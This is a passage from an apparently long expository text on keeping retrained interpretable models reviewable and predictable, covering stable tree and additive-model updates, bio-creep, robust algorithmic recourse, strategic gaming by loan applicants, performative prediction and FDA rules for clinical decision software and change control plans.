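The bank can remove this exposure by keeping the last approved version in use until a reviewer approves the next one, but then the model in use is older. With quarterly updates, it is 10 to 100 days old instead of 0 to 90. With weekly updates, a single reviewer can't keep up, because ten versions appear in 70 days and the reviewer finishes seven. A reviewer who always takes the newest version can still approve one every ten days, which keeps the model in use between 10 and 27 days old.

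### What waiting for a review costs

An older model makes more mistakes if there is drift. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh those mistakes against the cost of retraining. Their aim is to minimise

α × number of retrainings + sum, over all periods, of the error rate of the model in use

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. They note that α is large in high-stakes settings that require extensive validation. A reviewer's ten days therefore count as part of the cost of retraining.

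One of their tests used records of electricity prices in New South Wales, where the model predicts whether the price will rise or fall. When the retraining cost was low (α = 0.1), the best schedule in hindsight retrained the model an average of 5.6 times over about eight periods and achieved 83% accuracy. When the cost was high (α = 0.9), the best schedule never retrained it, and accuracy was 66%. Nobody knows the best schedule in advance, so the researchers' method forecasts the accuracy of present and future models, allows for uncertainty in those forecasts, and retrains when the estimated cost of doing so is lower than that of keeping the current model. At the low retraining cost, it retrained an average of 2.5 times and achieved 75% accuracy.

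A loss of 17 points would be far too much to pay for a review, but the outcomes that matter in medicine or lending may drift much more slowly than electricity prices. Suppose a model's error rate rises by δ percentage points for each day of its age, and reading a version prevents b points of error by removing faults. If reviews take less time than the gap between updates, waiting for them makes the model R days older on average, which costs δR. It also removes the unreviewed share of the time, R/T, which saves bR/T. Waiting is worthwhile if

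δT < b

The length of the review cancels out of the comparison, so the bank should wait if its model loses less accuracy between two updates than a reading adds. In the earlier example of a bank choosing between a black box and a readable model, this gain, b, was 0.3 points, or 1.5 with extra weight on mistakes caused by faults. With monthly updates, the bank should wait if drift lowers accuracy by less than that each month.

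### Choosing versions that change slowly

Ordinary retraining means picking the most accurate model each time, regardless of the previous one. In *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024) instead choose a whole series of models together. For each update, they train a set of candidates on resampled data and discard any whose error exceeds the best candidate's by more than a set tolerance. They then measure the distance between each remaining candidate and each candidate for the next update, and pick one model per update to minimize the total distance between consecutive models.

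Suppose a hospital has two acceptable trees in each of three quarters. Tree A is always slightly more accurate than tree B, and the distances are:

| From | To next quarter's A | To next quarter's B |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter, A | 9 | 4 |
| First quarter, B | 7 | 6 |
| Second quarter, A | 8 | 5 |
| Second quarter, B | 6 | 3 |

Ordinary retraining picks A every time, for a total distance of 9 + 8 = 17. The series A, B, B has a total of 4 + 3 = 7, the smallest of the eight possibilities. Finding it is like finding the shortest route on a map, where the models are towns and the distances between them are road lengths. With 25 candidates at each of ten updates, there are about 95 trillion possible series, but a program needs only 9 × 25 × 25 = 5,625 distances to find the one with the smallest total using a standard route-finding method.

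The program deploys only the last model in each series and builds a new series from the beginning when new data arrive. Bertsimas and Digalakis's earlier method for trees compared new trees with old ones in a single update, whereas this one relies on the idea that a model at the end of a slowly changing series will also resemble the next deployed model. The researchers prove that if two successive series start from the same model, the distance between their deployed models is at most the sum of all the steps in both series, since one can go back along the first series to the start and forward along the second. This guarantee is weak after many updates because the sum keeps growing.

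The researchers tested the method at a large hospital system in Connecticut, on 865,954 daily records from 168,815 patients. The models predict whether a patient will die or enter hospice care by the end of the stay. The hospital was retraining its models every six months and planned to do so every three or four months. The table compares the chosen series with ordinary retraining. The tolerance is how much accuracy they were willing to lose at each update.

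| Model | Less change, 1% tolerance | AUC lost | Less change, 10% tolerance | AUC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47% | 0.5% | 70% | 0.9% |
| Decision tree | 24% | none | 30% | 0.2% |
| Boosted trees | 23% | none | 25% | none |
| Neural network | 34% | 1.4% | 84% | 15.0% |

For logistic regression, the added stability is well worth the lost accuracy. Decision trees lose almost no accuracy, but at least 70% of the change remains, so a reviewer would still have a lot to read. The neural network's accuracy loss on new data was 15% at a tolerance of 10%, which contradicts the claim by Bertsimas and colleagues that this loss is always well below the tolerance. The tolerance applies to the data used for choosing models, so it can't guarantee accuracy on later patients.

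These percentages also describe change within one series, and most of the models in that series are never deployed. A reviewer deals with the difference between one deployed model and the next. The researchers also measured this difference for boosted trees over ten updates. Their method reduced it in eight updates, increased it in one and left it unchanged in one, for an average reduction of about 12% across all ten.

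### Penalising departures from the old model

A program can instead keep the old model in view while it trains the new one. Blørstad, Lunde and Blaser (2024), in *Stable Update of Regression Trees*, do this for trees that predict a number, such as days in hospital. They add a penalty to the usual squared error:

(actual − new prediction)² + γ × (old prediction − new prediction)²

If γ is the same for every case, each leaf of the new tree predicts

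(average outcome + γ × average old prediction) / (1 + γ)

Suppose the patients in a leaf stayed eight days on average and the old tree had predicted six. With γ at 0 the new tree predicts 8 days, with γ at 1 it predicts 7, and with γ at 2 it predicts about 6.7. The penalty also affects which questions the program picks, because the program uses the same formula to compare them. In a second version, γ is larger for cases where the old tree's prediction was more certain, so the new tree can depart further from the old tree's less certain predictions.

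The researchers tried 120 combinations of the two kinds of penalty on six data sets, with between 263 and 20,640 records. Every combination made predictions more stable than ordinary retraining did. On each data set, at least one combination was also no less accurate, and many were more accurate. Pulling a tree towards an earlier one can improve accuracy because a single tree depends heavily on chance, and the pull averages two noisy estimates, much as Breiman's voting averaged fifty. But very strong penalties eventually reduced accuracy over repeated updates.

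This method helps a patient who wants the same prediction as last month, but it may do little for a reviewer, because a tree's splits can change even when its predictions stay the same. Blørstad and colleagues say they did not study changes in tree structure.

Suzuki's method, which reduced changes in the paths, scores each possible question by adding the gain in accuracy to a second gain, which measures how much closer the question brings each case's conditions to those on its path through the old tree. If the old path covered patients aged 60 and over, a new cut-off at 61 scores higher on this second gain than one at 70. By default, only cases that the old tree got right count towards the second gain, but users can choose others. A hospital could count only patients on paths that a reviewer has approved, so that those paths tend to be kept. Training took at most about twice as long as usual.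 Nobody has yet tested whether the closer match helps people who work with the trees, which Suzuki leaves to future research.

In *Tree of Concepts*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and never change the tree. They train a shallow tree once and treat each leaf as a fixed category, such as "older patients with low oxygen". A neural network learns to place patients in these categories, and a second trainable part learns to predict the outcome from the categories. Updates change only these two parts. In a test on heart disease data that arrived one age group at a time, this model had an AUC of 0.80 on earlier age groups, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary decision tree and 0.78 for boosted trees. All three models could reuse some old records.

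Approving the categories is not enough to approve the model. The categories stay the same after an update, but the risk that a category implies can become much higher. The network can also place patients in a category whose conditions they do not meet, so the written rule is not always the reason for the output.

### Trees that grow as evidence arrives

A Hoeffding tree never starts again from scratch. Its program passes each new record down to a leaf and updates the counts there. It turns the leaf into a question only when the best question beats the second best by more than

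ε = √(r² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of records that have reached the leaf, r is the range of the score used to compare questions, and δ is the accepted chance of choosing wrongly. (This δ has nothing to do with the rate of drift above.) With r at 1 and δ at one in ten million, ε is 0.09 after 1,000 records and 0.03 after 10,000. A question that leads by 0.05 has to wait for about 3,200 records.

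A Hoeffding tree waits for a clear leader before adding a question, which addresses the near-ties that make ordinary trees unstable. Two almost equally good questions could keep it waiting indefinitely, so programs usually accept the leader once the required margin, ε, is small, and chance can still affect the choice. A basic Hoeffding tree also keeps an early question even after drift has made it a poor one. The Hoeffding adaptive tree monitors the errors in each branch and replaces a branch that has got worse. A dynamic model tree puts a small linear formula in each leaf to absorb gradual changes, and adds or removes a question only when the fall in error justifies it.

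The evidence is mixed on whether Hoeffding trees are the easiest to keep under review. Suzuki compared the basic and adaptive versions with batch retraining on ten data sets, as the number of records grew from 1,000 to 2,000. The Hoeffding trees made larger errors, and on most data sets their explanations changed more than those of the penalised trees. For a spam filter, the average change in an email's conditions was 2.35 with the penalty, 4.17 with ordinary retraining, 13.23 for the basic Hoeffding tree and 18.83 for the adaptive one.

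The distance between two versions of a tree is an imperfect guide to how long a review will take. The Hoeffding trees for spam had mostly kept their old splits and grown new branches underneath, often testing for words that the old trees ignored. The distance measure counts this as a large change because many emails now have to meet extra conditions. But a reviewer who knows the old tree can go straight to the new branches, whereas ordinary retraining may have moved cut-offs anywhere.

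Accuracy is a more serious problem. Suzuki also ran the adaptive tree on the New South Wales electricity records, with updates every one, two or four weeks. In some periods it made more mistakes than a tree never updated after the first batch. Trees retrained on each new batch had lower and steadier error rates.

### Car insurance and the distance between curves

Additive models change in a way that is easier to follow, because each input has its own curve. Côté and Côté measure how far the curves move in an update:

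distance = √(average over customers of the sum over all terms of (new curve − old curve)²)

The curves add up to the logarithm of the predicted number or cost of claims, so a rise of 0.2 in one curve multiplies the prediction by about 1.22. Suppose the curve for age rises by 0.2 for drivers under 25, who make up a tenth of customers, and nothing else changes. The distance is √(0.1 × 0.2²), or 0.063. If the curve for region also falls by 0.2 for the same drivers, their predictions return to their original values, but the distance grows to 0.089.

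Because the squared distance is a sum, an insurer can split it by input or by customer to see where to look first. In the explainable boosting machine (EBM) for Belgian claim numbers, the curves for car age, driver age, latitude and longitude changed most, apart from the pair terms that were added or removed.

Côté and Côté used three public data sets from Norway, Belgium and France. For each they predicted the number of claims, the average cost of a claim and the total cost, which gives nine comparisons. They used a random 70% of the customers as the old data and added the other 30% as the update. The table shows the distances for the number of claims.

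| Data | Customers | Linear model | EBM | EBM started from the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 183,999 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Belgium | 163,212 | 0.021 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| France | 100,021 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.063 |

Linear models changed least on the Belgian and French data for all three outcomes. On the Norwegian data, where every input was categorical, the EBM changed less than the linear models.

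The researchers call the EBM a compromise between stability and accuracy, which fits the Belgian data well. On the French data, the EBM was the most accurate model for two of the three outcomes, but its predicted number of claims changed by 10.6% on average, compared with 8.5% for XGBoost and 4.1% for the linear model. On the Norwegian data, the linear model was more accurate than the EBM for two of the three outcomes, so an insurer there would have little reason to choose the EBM as a compromise.

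The last column of the table shows the most useful result. Instead of training the new EBM from scratch, Côté and Côté started it from the old version's predictions, so each new curve is the old curve plus a learned correction. This cut the distance by 49% to 71% in eight of the nine comparisons but raised it by about 3% for the average cost of Norwegian claims. The average change in predictions fell by 48% to 88%. The error measure rose by less than 1% in most cases and by about 2% in the worst, the total cost of Belgian claims.

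Starting training from the old version made practically no difference to the linear models. Their training is algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense, so it reaches the same solution from any starting point. The solution an EBM reaches depends on where its training starts.

They also tried keeping the old version's training settings, such as the number of leaves in each small tree. The effect on the EBM's distance ranged from a 41% reduction to a slight increase. Also keeping the same pairs of inputs reduced the distance further in some cases, by up to 17%. Keeping the pairs but not the settings had no consistent effect on the distance, but a reviewer would at least not face terms that nobody has read.

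These results are encouraging for a single update without drift. The new customers came from the same population as the old ones, so the old model was a good starting point. If the population had changed, a model tied to its predecessor might keep outdated patterns. Starting from the old version also wouldn't preserve a doctor's repairs. If a hospital deleted the asthma curve from its pneumonia model and started the next version from the edited one, the new records would still contain the same pattern, and the correction learned from them would probably bring the curve back. The hospital would have to repeat the edit after every update or hold that curve at zero.

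### Reading only the differences

If two versions of a model are similar enough, a reviewer can read only what has changed. With an additive model, the reviewer subtracts each old curve from the new one and looks at those that have moved by more than some limit. In a model with 15 inputs, that might be three graphs.

Some models keep more of their parts than others when they are refitted. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes CALM, an additive model that can give an input different curves for different groups, using a small tree to define the groups. The researchers refitted it on five overlapping samples, each with 80% of the records. For 71% of the 376 inputs they examined, the whole tree was the same in all five versions. That figure probably overstates the method's stability, because an input with no tree in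 any version also counts as agreement. Two versions can also have the same tree but different curves.

Comparing the diagrams of two decision trees helps little once the first question has changed. A computer can instead find every pair of leaves, one from each tree, that the same person could reach, and list the pairs that give different answers. Two trees with 20 leaves each have at most 400 pairs to check. The list is empty for the two ward trees that agree on every person, and it has one line for the welfare tree whose cut-off moved from $20,000 to $20,500. If the computer adds the number of applicants to each line, the reviewer can also see that this small shift affects 30% of them.

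If a full review takes ten days and a review of only the changes takes two, a bank that updates its model monthly would need 32 days of review a year (one full review and eleven short ones) instead of 120. With weekly updates, one reviewer could keep up, and the model in use would be unreviewed 29% of the time instead of 100%.

If reviewers read only the differences between versions, nobody rechecks the parts that stayed the same. If the first reader had a 60% chance of spotting a serious fault, there is a 40% chance that they missed it, and it may stay for years in a model that changes slowly. An unchanged rule can also become a bad one. An income limit of $20,000 excludes more people every year that wages rise, but a comparison of versions would show no change. And a list of changed answers leaves out people who get the same answer for a new reason, which matters if they want to contest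 it.

### When small changes add up

Reviewers can approve every change to a model and still end up with one that none of them would have approved as a whole. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, calling it bio-creep, a term from drug trials. A company can sometimes get a new drug approved by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If regulators compare each new drug only with the last, they can approve a series of drugs that are each slightly worse than the one before.

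The researchers treat an update as acceptable if at least one measure of accuracy improves and none falls by more than a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is two points, and a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans finds 87% of blockages and correctly clears 89% of patients without one, as a real product called ContaCT did. If each update raises the first figure by 0.1 points and lowers the second by 1.9, every update passes. After ten updates, the program finds 88% of blockages but correctly clears only 70% of patients without one, a trade no hospital would have accepted in a single update.

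Comparing each update with the first approved version keeps the total loss within the margin. But it also lets a program that has improved a lot fall back almost to where it began. Under either rule, harmful updates can also pass by chance. If a test wrongly passes 5% of them, a company that proposes 20 will get one through on average. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, accuracy regularly declined under simple rules like these two. Rules that limited the expected number or share of bad approvals over the whole series kept this decline under control and still let most of the good updates through. The simulations assumed that the patients did not change over time.

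Feng and colleagues consider only accuracy, but a model's form can drift in the same way. Suppose a welfare office reviews any curve that moves by more than 0.05 in a month, and the curve for people who have recently moved house rises by 0.03 every month. No update triggers a review, but after a year the curve has risen by 0.36, which multiplies those people's odds of an investigation by 1.43.

Frequent updates can hide a large change by dividing it into smaller steps. In Suzuki's electricity test, the adaptive tree's explanations changed little when it was updated every week or two, but sometimes jumped clearly when it was updated every four weeks. In the Connecticut hospital data, updating every three months instead of every six or nine cut the distance between successive boosted-tree models from 0.30–0.37 to roughly 0.21–0.28. Over a year, four steps of that size add up to between 0.84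 and 1.1, while two half-yearly steps add up to between 0.60 and 0.74. Some of these changes may cancel out, so measuring the net change requires comparing the current model directly with the one from a year earlier.

An office should compare each new version of its model with both the version it replaces and the last one that somebody read in full. If no update moves the model by more than s, then k updates can't move it by more than k × s. An office that allows 0.05 per update and 0.20 in total can therefore make four updates without exceeding the total limit, and often more, because the changes rarely all go in the same direction. It should choose these limits before the updates begin, as in the change-control plans that some regulators now accept. It should also set a date for a full review even if the model hardly moves, since the unchanged parts may contain faults that the first reader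 missed. If a version exceeds a limit, the office should read the whole model again rather than reject it for that reason, because a good model has to change when the world does and the new version may well be better.

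## Predictability for the people a model judges

A bank can review every new version of its lending model on time and still let applicants down. Suppose its decision tree refuses anyone who owes more than $12,000. In March the bank turns down a woman who owes $15,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan with $3,000 less debt. She sells her car to pay off $3,000 and applies again in September. By then the bank has retrained the tree and the limit is $11,500, so the bank refuses her again.

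Both trees were easy to read. An auditor could have approved each of them, and a lawyer could show exactly why she failed each time. But she lacked predictability, because she could not work out in advance how the bank would treat her if she did as it suggested. Inspectability concerns what one version of a model does, while predictability also depends on how long the bank keeps using that version, or at least keeps giving her the same answer.

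### Why courts follow their own past decisions

Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat predictability as a requirement separate from transparency. Their analogy is *stare decisis*, the legal principle that judges follow past precedent whenever possible. People can write contracts only if they know how a court will enforce them. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view, the legal system's job is to provide a predictable environment in which citizens can optimise their own lives, not necessarily to optimise society. They admit that an engineer may find the principle incomprehensible, because it ties the future to the past while technology keeps improving.

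The only advantage the paper claims for decision trees over neural networks is that they are easier to inspect, though people sometimes cite it as favoring trees for their predictability too. The narrower claim is safer, since retraining can change every question in a tree.

Under *stare decisis*, courts give an earlier ruling some weight simply because it came first. By that standard, the bank treated the woman badly in September, even if the new limit was more accurate, because she had made an expensive decision based on the old one. Ordinary retraining gives the earlier model no such weight. Blørstad and colleagues add it by penalizing departures from a tree's old predictions, and the bank could set that penalty as high as it liked. More narrowly, it could keep the old limit only for people who had acted on its advice.

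### The case for letting norms change

Chris Santos-Lang, a software designer who also trained in philosophy, is the usual opponent in this debate. People attribute to him the argument, from a 2002 paper, that the norms of any age must be free to change, including transparency and predictability, and that people are harder targets than machines for criminal hackers partly because they don't fully live up to those norms. The reasoning seems to be that a machine with fixed, known rules fails the same way every time, so a trick that works once will work again.

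In *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011), a short note on the 2002 paper, he writes that people have no more reason to expect learning machines to turn out badly than to expect it of their own children. The comparison doesn't help the loan applicant much, because grown children who reject their parents' norms can explain themselves and answer for broken promises, and a retrained decision tree can't.

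Santos-Lang, in *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* (2014), sorts machines by how they evaluate options. "Institutional" machines, like a calculator, apply fixed rules and give predictable output. "Negotiator" machines switch to whichever strategy has worked best so far. "Gadfly" machines use randomness to generate alternatives and never become predictable, and "relational" machines respond mainly to their closest neighbours in a network. In this scheme, the bank's tree is institutional and the retraining process that replaces it is a negotiator. He argues that inherited norms are likely to be imperfect and that a mixture of types can solve more problems than any one type, much as a population with several blood types can survive more kinds of plague.

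Part of his evidence is that every society that survived into the modern era had this diversity. That is weak support, since there is no society without it to compare them with. But the idea applies sensibly to lending. If every bank used the same decision tree, a woman refused by one would be refused by all of them, the predicament Bostrom and Yudkowsky found so frustrating. Ten banks with ten different trees would give her other chances, and none would have to change its rule without warning, so each could still keep its word to its own applicants. In the abstract of his chapter *Moral ecology approaches to machine ethics*, he similarly favours mixing approaches across individuals rather than within each one.

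Santos-Lang now says on his website that readers misunderstood the positive part of an early paper, and that a later essay, *The Method of Convergent Realism* (2022), expresses it better. The essay asks what procedures would let a society's answers to moral and scientific questions eventually settle on the truth, and it gives precedent a large role. Santos-Lang wrote the rules for a research ethics committee in Belleville, Wisconsin, which require researchers to list earlier opinions on similar cases and the ethical considerations they weighed, and to defend any departure from precedent. The committee's first opinion cited two precedents and 26 considerations. A new conclusion may contradict an old one, but it has to address what the old reasoning took into account. Once scientists knew that radiation was harmful, for example, researchers had to consider it even if earlier committees had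 approved similar work without doing so.

This comes close to *stare decisis* with a clear procedure for overruling. Suppose the bank lowered its limit because unemployment had risen and people who owed $12,000 had begun to default. It could state that reason, and the woman could dispute it. But if the limit changed only because a few hundred new records made one of two nearly tied cut-offs score slightly better, the bank would have no such reason to give, and a rule like the Belleville committee's would not justify the change. Retraining often changes decision trees in this second way.

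Santos-Lang's method also puts expiration dates on conclusions, so that old ones get tested again. The bank could do the same with its advice. A letter sent in March could guarantee the $12,000 limit to this applicant until the end of September. Suppose 300 people a year act on such letters in time, the current model would refuse 90 of them, and honouring the letters leads to four extra defaults at $6,000 each. The guarantee then costs the bank $24,000 a year, or $80 for each person who relied on it.

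### How advice stops working

Computer scientists call this kind of advice algorithmic recourse. The usual methods look for the smallest change in an applicant's circumstances that would turn a refusal into an approval. That change takes the applicant just past the model's decision boundary, so even a small update to the model can reverse the approval.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, found that advice from the leading methods could become invalid when a model was updated after any of three kinds of change in the data: the passage of time, a move to other places, or corrections to the records. They also proved that there is a trade-off between how easy the advice is to follow and how likely it is to stay valid after an update.

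A simple model of the woman's case shows how the trade-off arises. Suppose the debt limit six months from now will equal today's plus a random change, which follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $1,000. If she pays off m dollars more than the bank advised, then

chance of a second refusal = Φ(−m / 1,000)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

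| Total debt paid off | Margin below today's limit | Chance of a second refusal |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $0 | 50% |
| $3,500 | $500 | 31% |
| $4,000 | $1,000 | 16% |
| $5,000 | $2,000 | 2% |

If she follows the advice exactly, she has an even chance of a second refusal. The bank's usual measures of stability could easily miss this, because an update that changes the answer for only 2% of all applicants can change it for a much larger share of those who followed the bank's advice. Those people are concentrated at the boundary, where the changes happen.

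Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, build the margin into the advice. Their method, ROAR, looks for the new set of facts x′ that minimises

(worst penalty for a refusal of x′, over all small changes to the model) + λ × (cost of moving from x to x′)

where x is the applicant's present situation and λ sets how much the cost counts. The advice therefore has to work even if the model changes in the way that hurts the applicant most, within limits chosen beforehand. They proved that the extra cost of following such advice is bounded, and in their experiments it held up better after updates than ordinary advice did.

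But the applicant pays that extra cost. In the table, she has to pay off $5,000 instead of $3,000 to keep her risk of refusal at 2%, and if the limit never moves, she has sold more of her belongings than she needed to. The bank can cover the same risk more cheaply by honouring its letters, because it spreads the occasional loss over many applicants.

A margin also helps only if debt still affects the decision in September. If the retrained tree first checks how long she has been in her job and rejects everyone with less than two years, paying off all $15,000 won't help. Changing the tree's structure can therefore harm an applicant who is trying to plan, as well as the reviewer who has to reread it.

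### Gaming a published rule

Telling applicants how to get a loan also tells them how to cheat. Bostrom and Yudkowsky list robustness against manipulation as a further requirement. In their example of a scanner that checks airline luggage for bombs, someone might search for a shape that stops the scanner from recognising a pistol placed next to it. An applicant with access to a published decision tree doesn't have to search, because they can find the path that ends in a refusal and see which answer to change.

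Strategic classification is the study of models whose subjects respond in this way. In the basic version, the bank announces its rule, and each applicant then changes their facts if the loan is worth more to them than the change costs. Suppose the bank approves anyone with at least $5,000 in savings, and its 100 applicants have savings spread evenly between zero and $10,000. The loan is worth $200 to each applicant, and they can borrow money for the day of the application for $100 per $1,000.

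If nobody fakes, 50 people qualify. Once the rule is public, anyone with at least $3,000 gains by borrowing the rest, so 70 qualify, including 20 the bank meant to refuse. The bank can respond by raising the limit to $7,000. Then only people with $5,000 or more of their own gain by reaching the limit, and the bank approves the 50 it wanted. But 20 of those 50 have less than $7,000, so they have to borrow too, at an average cost of $100, and any who are too honest to do so don't get a loan.

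Paying off debt is different because it leaves the applicant better able to repay a loan, so the bank should welcome a rule that encourages it. The bank can therefore check its decision tree for answers that are easy to fake, and remove or verify them. That is harder with a black box, which may depend on such an answer without the bank knowing.

Secrecy is the most obvious alternative. It works best against people who apply only once, as most honest applicants do. A broker who can submit applications with different savings figures needs only seven to locate a limit between zero and $10,000 to within $80, because each result halves the remaining range. Secrecy also leaves the refused woman without advice to follow, and the law may entitle applicants to know the bank's reasons.

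Changing the rule frequently has a similar drawback, because it does more damage to slow, genuine improvement than to quick fraud. Suppose the debt limit moves at random every month, with a standard deviation of $400. Someone who fakes an answer in a day relies on information that is at most a month old. The woman who sold her car relied on information that was six months old, and over six months the standard deviation grows to about $980 (400 × √6).

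The argument about hackers is more persuasive if the randomness goes into the checking and the rule stays put. Santos-Lang notes that people usually meet gadfly machines as components of larger systems that limit their output. A bank could publish its savings rule and verify a random quarter of applications against several months of statements. If people caught faking lose the loan and pay a $600 charge, their expected gain is

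0.75 × $200 − 0.25 × $600 = $0

before they have paid anything to borrow the money. Honest applicants would only have to provide statements now and then, and they would still know the rule.

### When retraining settles down

Gaming also changes the data. Before the bank published its savings limit, people above it generally repaid their loans. Afterwards, 20 of the 70 people above it had borrowed money to get there. Savings now predict repayment less well, so the next version of the model will be different. Applicants will then respond to that version, which will change the data again.

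*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a website gives a prominent place to a video it predicts people will like, so more people watch it. A forecast of light traffic on a road brings more drivers there. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, without jumps, at least one forecast matches the outcome it causes.

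For machine learning, the corresponding idea is a performatively stable model. After the bank deploys it and people respond, retraining on the new data gives the same model back. The main theorem, by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, says when repeated retraining reaches such a model. Let ε measure how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, β how strongly a change in the data shifts the slope of the training error, and γ how steeply that error curves upwards around its minimum. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

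εβ / γ < 1

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most this ratio. If the ratio is 0.5, three rounds remove at least seven eighths of the distance. At 0.9, the guarantee covers only about a quarter of it. In plain terms, the bank's rule settles down if people don't respond to it too strongly.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when they do. His starting assumption is that part of the outcome has nothing to do with the model. In a lending version of his equations,

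actual risk = s + b × predicted risk

where s is that independent part, the stable signal, and b is the strength of the feedback. Suppose a borrower has s = 6%, and a higher predicted risk means a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. With b at 0.5, a prediction of 10% produces an actual risk of 11%. The next model predicts 11%, which produces 11.5%, and the predictions approach 12%, where they come true.

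With b at 1.2, each prediction produces a larger one, and the numbers run away. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that analysts normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of size p, the update becomes

new prediction = (s + b × old prediction) / (1 + p)

and it converges whenever b, if positive, is less than 1 + p. So a large enough penalty can control any amount of positive feedback. With p at 0.5, the borrower's predicted risk settles at 20%.

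A settled prediction can still be wrong or harmful. In the last example, the bank keeps predicting 20% while the actual risk is 30%, because the penalty keeps the prediction low. In the example that settled at 12%, the prediction is correct, but the borrower's risk would have been only 6% if the bank had charged as if it expected no default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that people see under such a model never provide evidence against it.

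Feedback can also differ between people. Suppose two borrowers both have a stable signal of 6%, but one has savings to absorb a higher interest rate, so that borrower's b is 0.2 instead of 0.5. Their predictions settle at 7.5% and 12%. Both figures would match outcomes, although the gap between them comes entirely from how the borrowers respond to the bank's interest rates.

One of Hardt's results could spare applicants some of the changes. If the feedback stays constant, three successive predictions are enough to calculate the end point of retraining. With predictions of 10%, 11% and 11.5%, the second step is half the size of the first, so b is 0.5, s is 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 6%, and the end point is 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12%. The bank could move to 12% at once and stop retraining. This no longer works if the economy changes in the meantime. With a large enough penalty, the effect of the starting model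 still fades over repeated retraining, but under arbitrary changes there may be no single model to settle on.

These results also apply to some models better than others. The theorem by Perdomo and colleagues needs a training error that changes smoothly, and Hardt's basic results assume enough data to remove chance. A decision tree can switch abruptly from one input to another when it is retrained. Suppose the bank's tree can use only one input, and savings and time in a job predict repayment about equally well when nobody fakes them. If the tree uses savings, people fake their savings, and the next tree uses time in a job. People then stop faking their savings and exaggerate how long they have worked, so the tree after that goes back to savings. Retraining could alternate between the two indefinitely, and someone who spent six months building up real savings might apply when the tree is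 using time in a job. An additive model can give some weight to both inputs and shift that weight gradually, so retraining could settle somewhere in between.

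## What regulators require of reviewable models that change

A hospital or bank that retrains its model must also satisfy regulators. How well the regulators' rules protect patients and borrowers depends on whether the model must be readable and on what its owner must do before using a new version.

### Medical software that doctors can review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test. It must advise health professionals, not patients, without replacing their judgement. It must be intended to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily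 on the software.

This review condition legally rewards something close to inspectability. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, the FDA recommends telling professionals what the software is for, which facts it uses, how its developers built and tested it, and on which patients. The output should also point out missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. But a general description of the method is enough, and the FDA gives "AI/ML techniques" as an example. Its advice is the same for complex and secret software, so a black box could qualify if it came with enough information.

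One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Doctors have time to think about its advice, but it fails the review condition because they can't see which facts it takes from the patient's record, how the test cases differed from the training cases, or which variables most influenced the advice. A decision tree would show which facts it uses and which ones decided the case, but not where the test patients came from.

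The FDA doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also says that automation bias gets worse in emergencies. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate a program that uses a few ordinary facts to predict future heart trouble, unless the prediction is for the next 24 hours.

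Even a very short model can count as a medical device under these rules. A nurse can read the ward tree's two questions in seconds, but the tree would almost certainly be a device if the hospital used it to sound an alarm about patients in immediate danger. So would a tree that used hourly oxygen readings, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a signal. The FDA's caution is reasonable, given how often people in experiments fail to check models even without time pressure. But the condition requires only that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation, not that they do so. The FDA says only that developers may sometimes need to run usability tests.

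The guidance contains almost nothing about retraining. The maker of exempt software can change it without asking the FDA, as long as the new version still meets the four conditions. A company could therefore replace every question in an exempt decision tree. It would have to keep its description of the software accurate, but no one would have to check that doctors had read the new description. This matters because the exemption depends more than any other American rule on people reading the basis for a model's advice.

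### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

The maker of a regulated device normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its software every month could therefore have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022 Congress added an alternative to the law, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out the planned changes without applying again. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff stressed that such plans are optional.

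The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The description of modifications lists each intended change, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of camera. It also states how often changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with the pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

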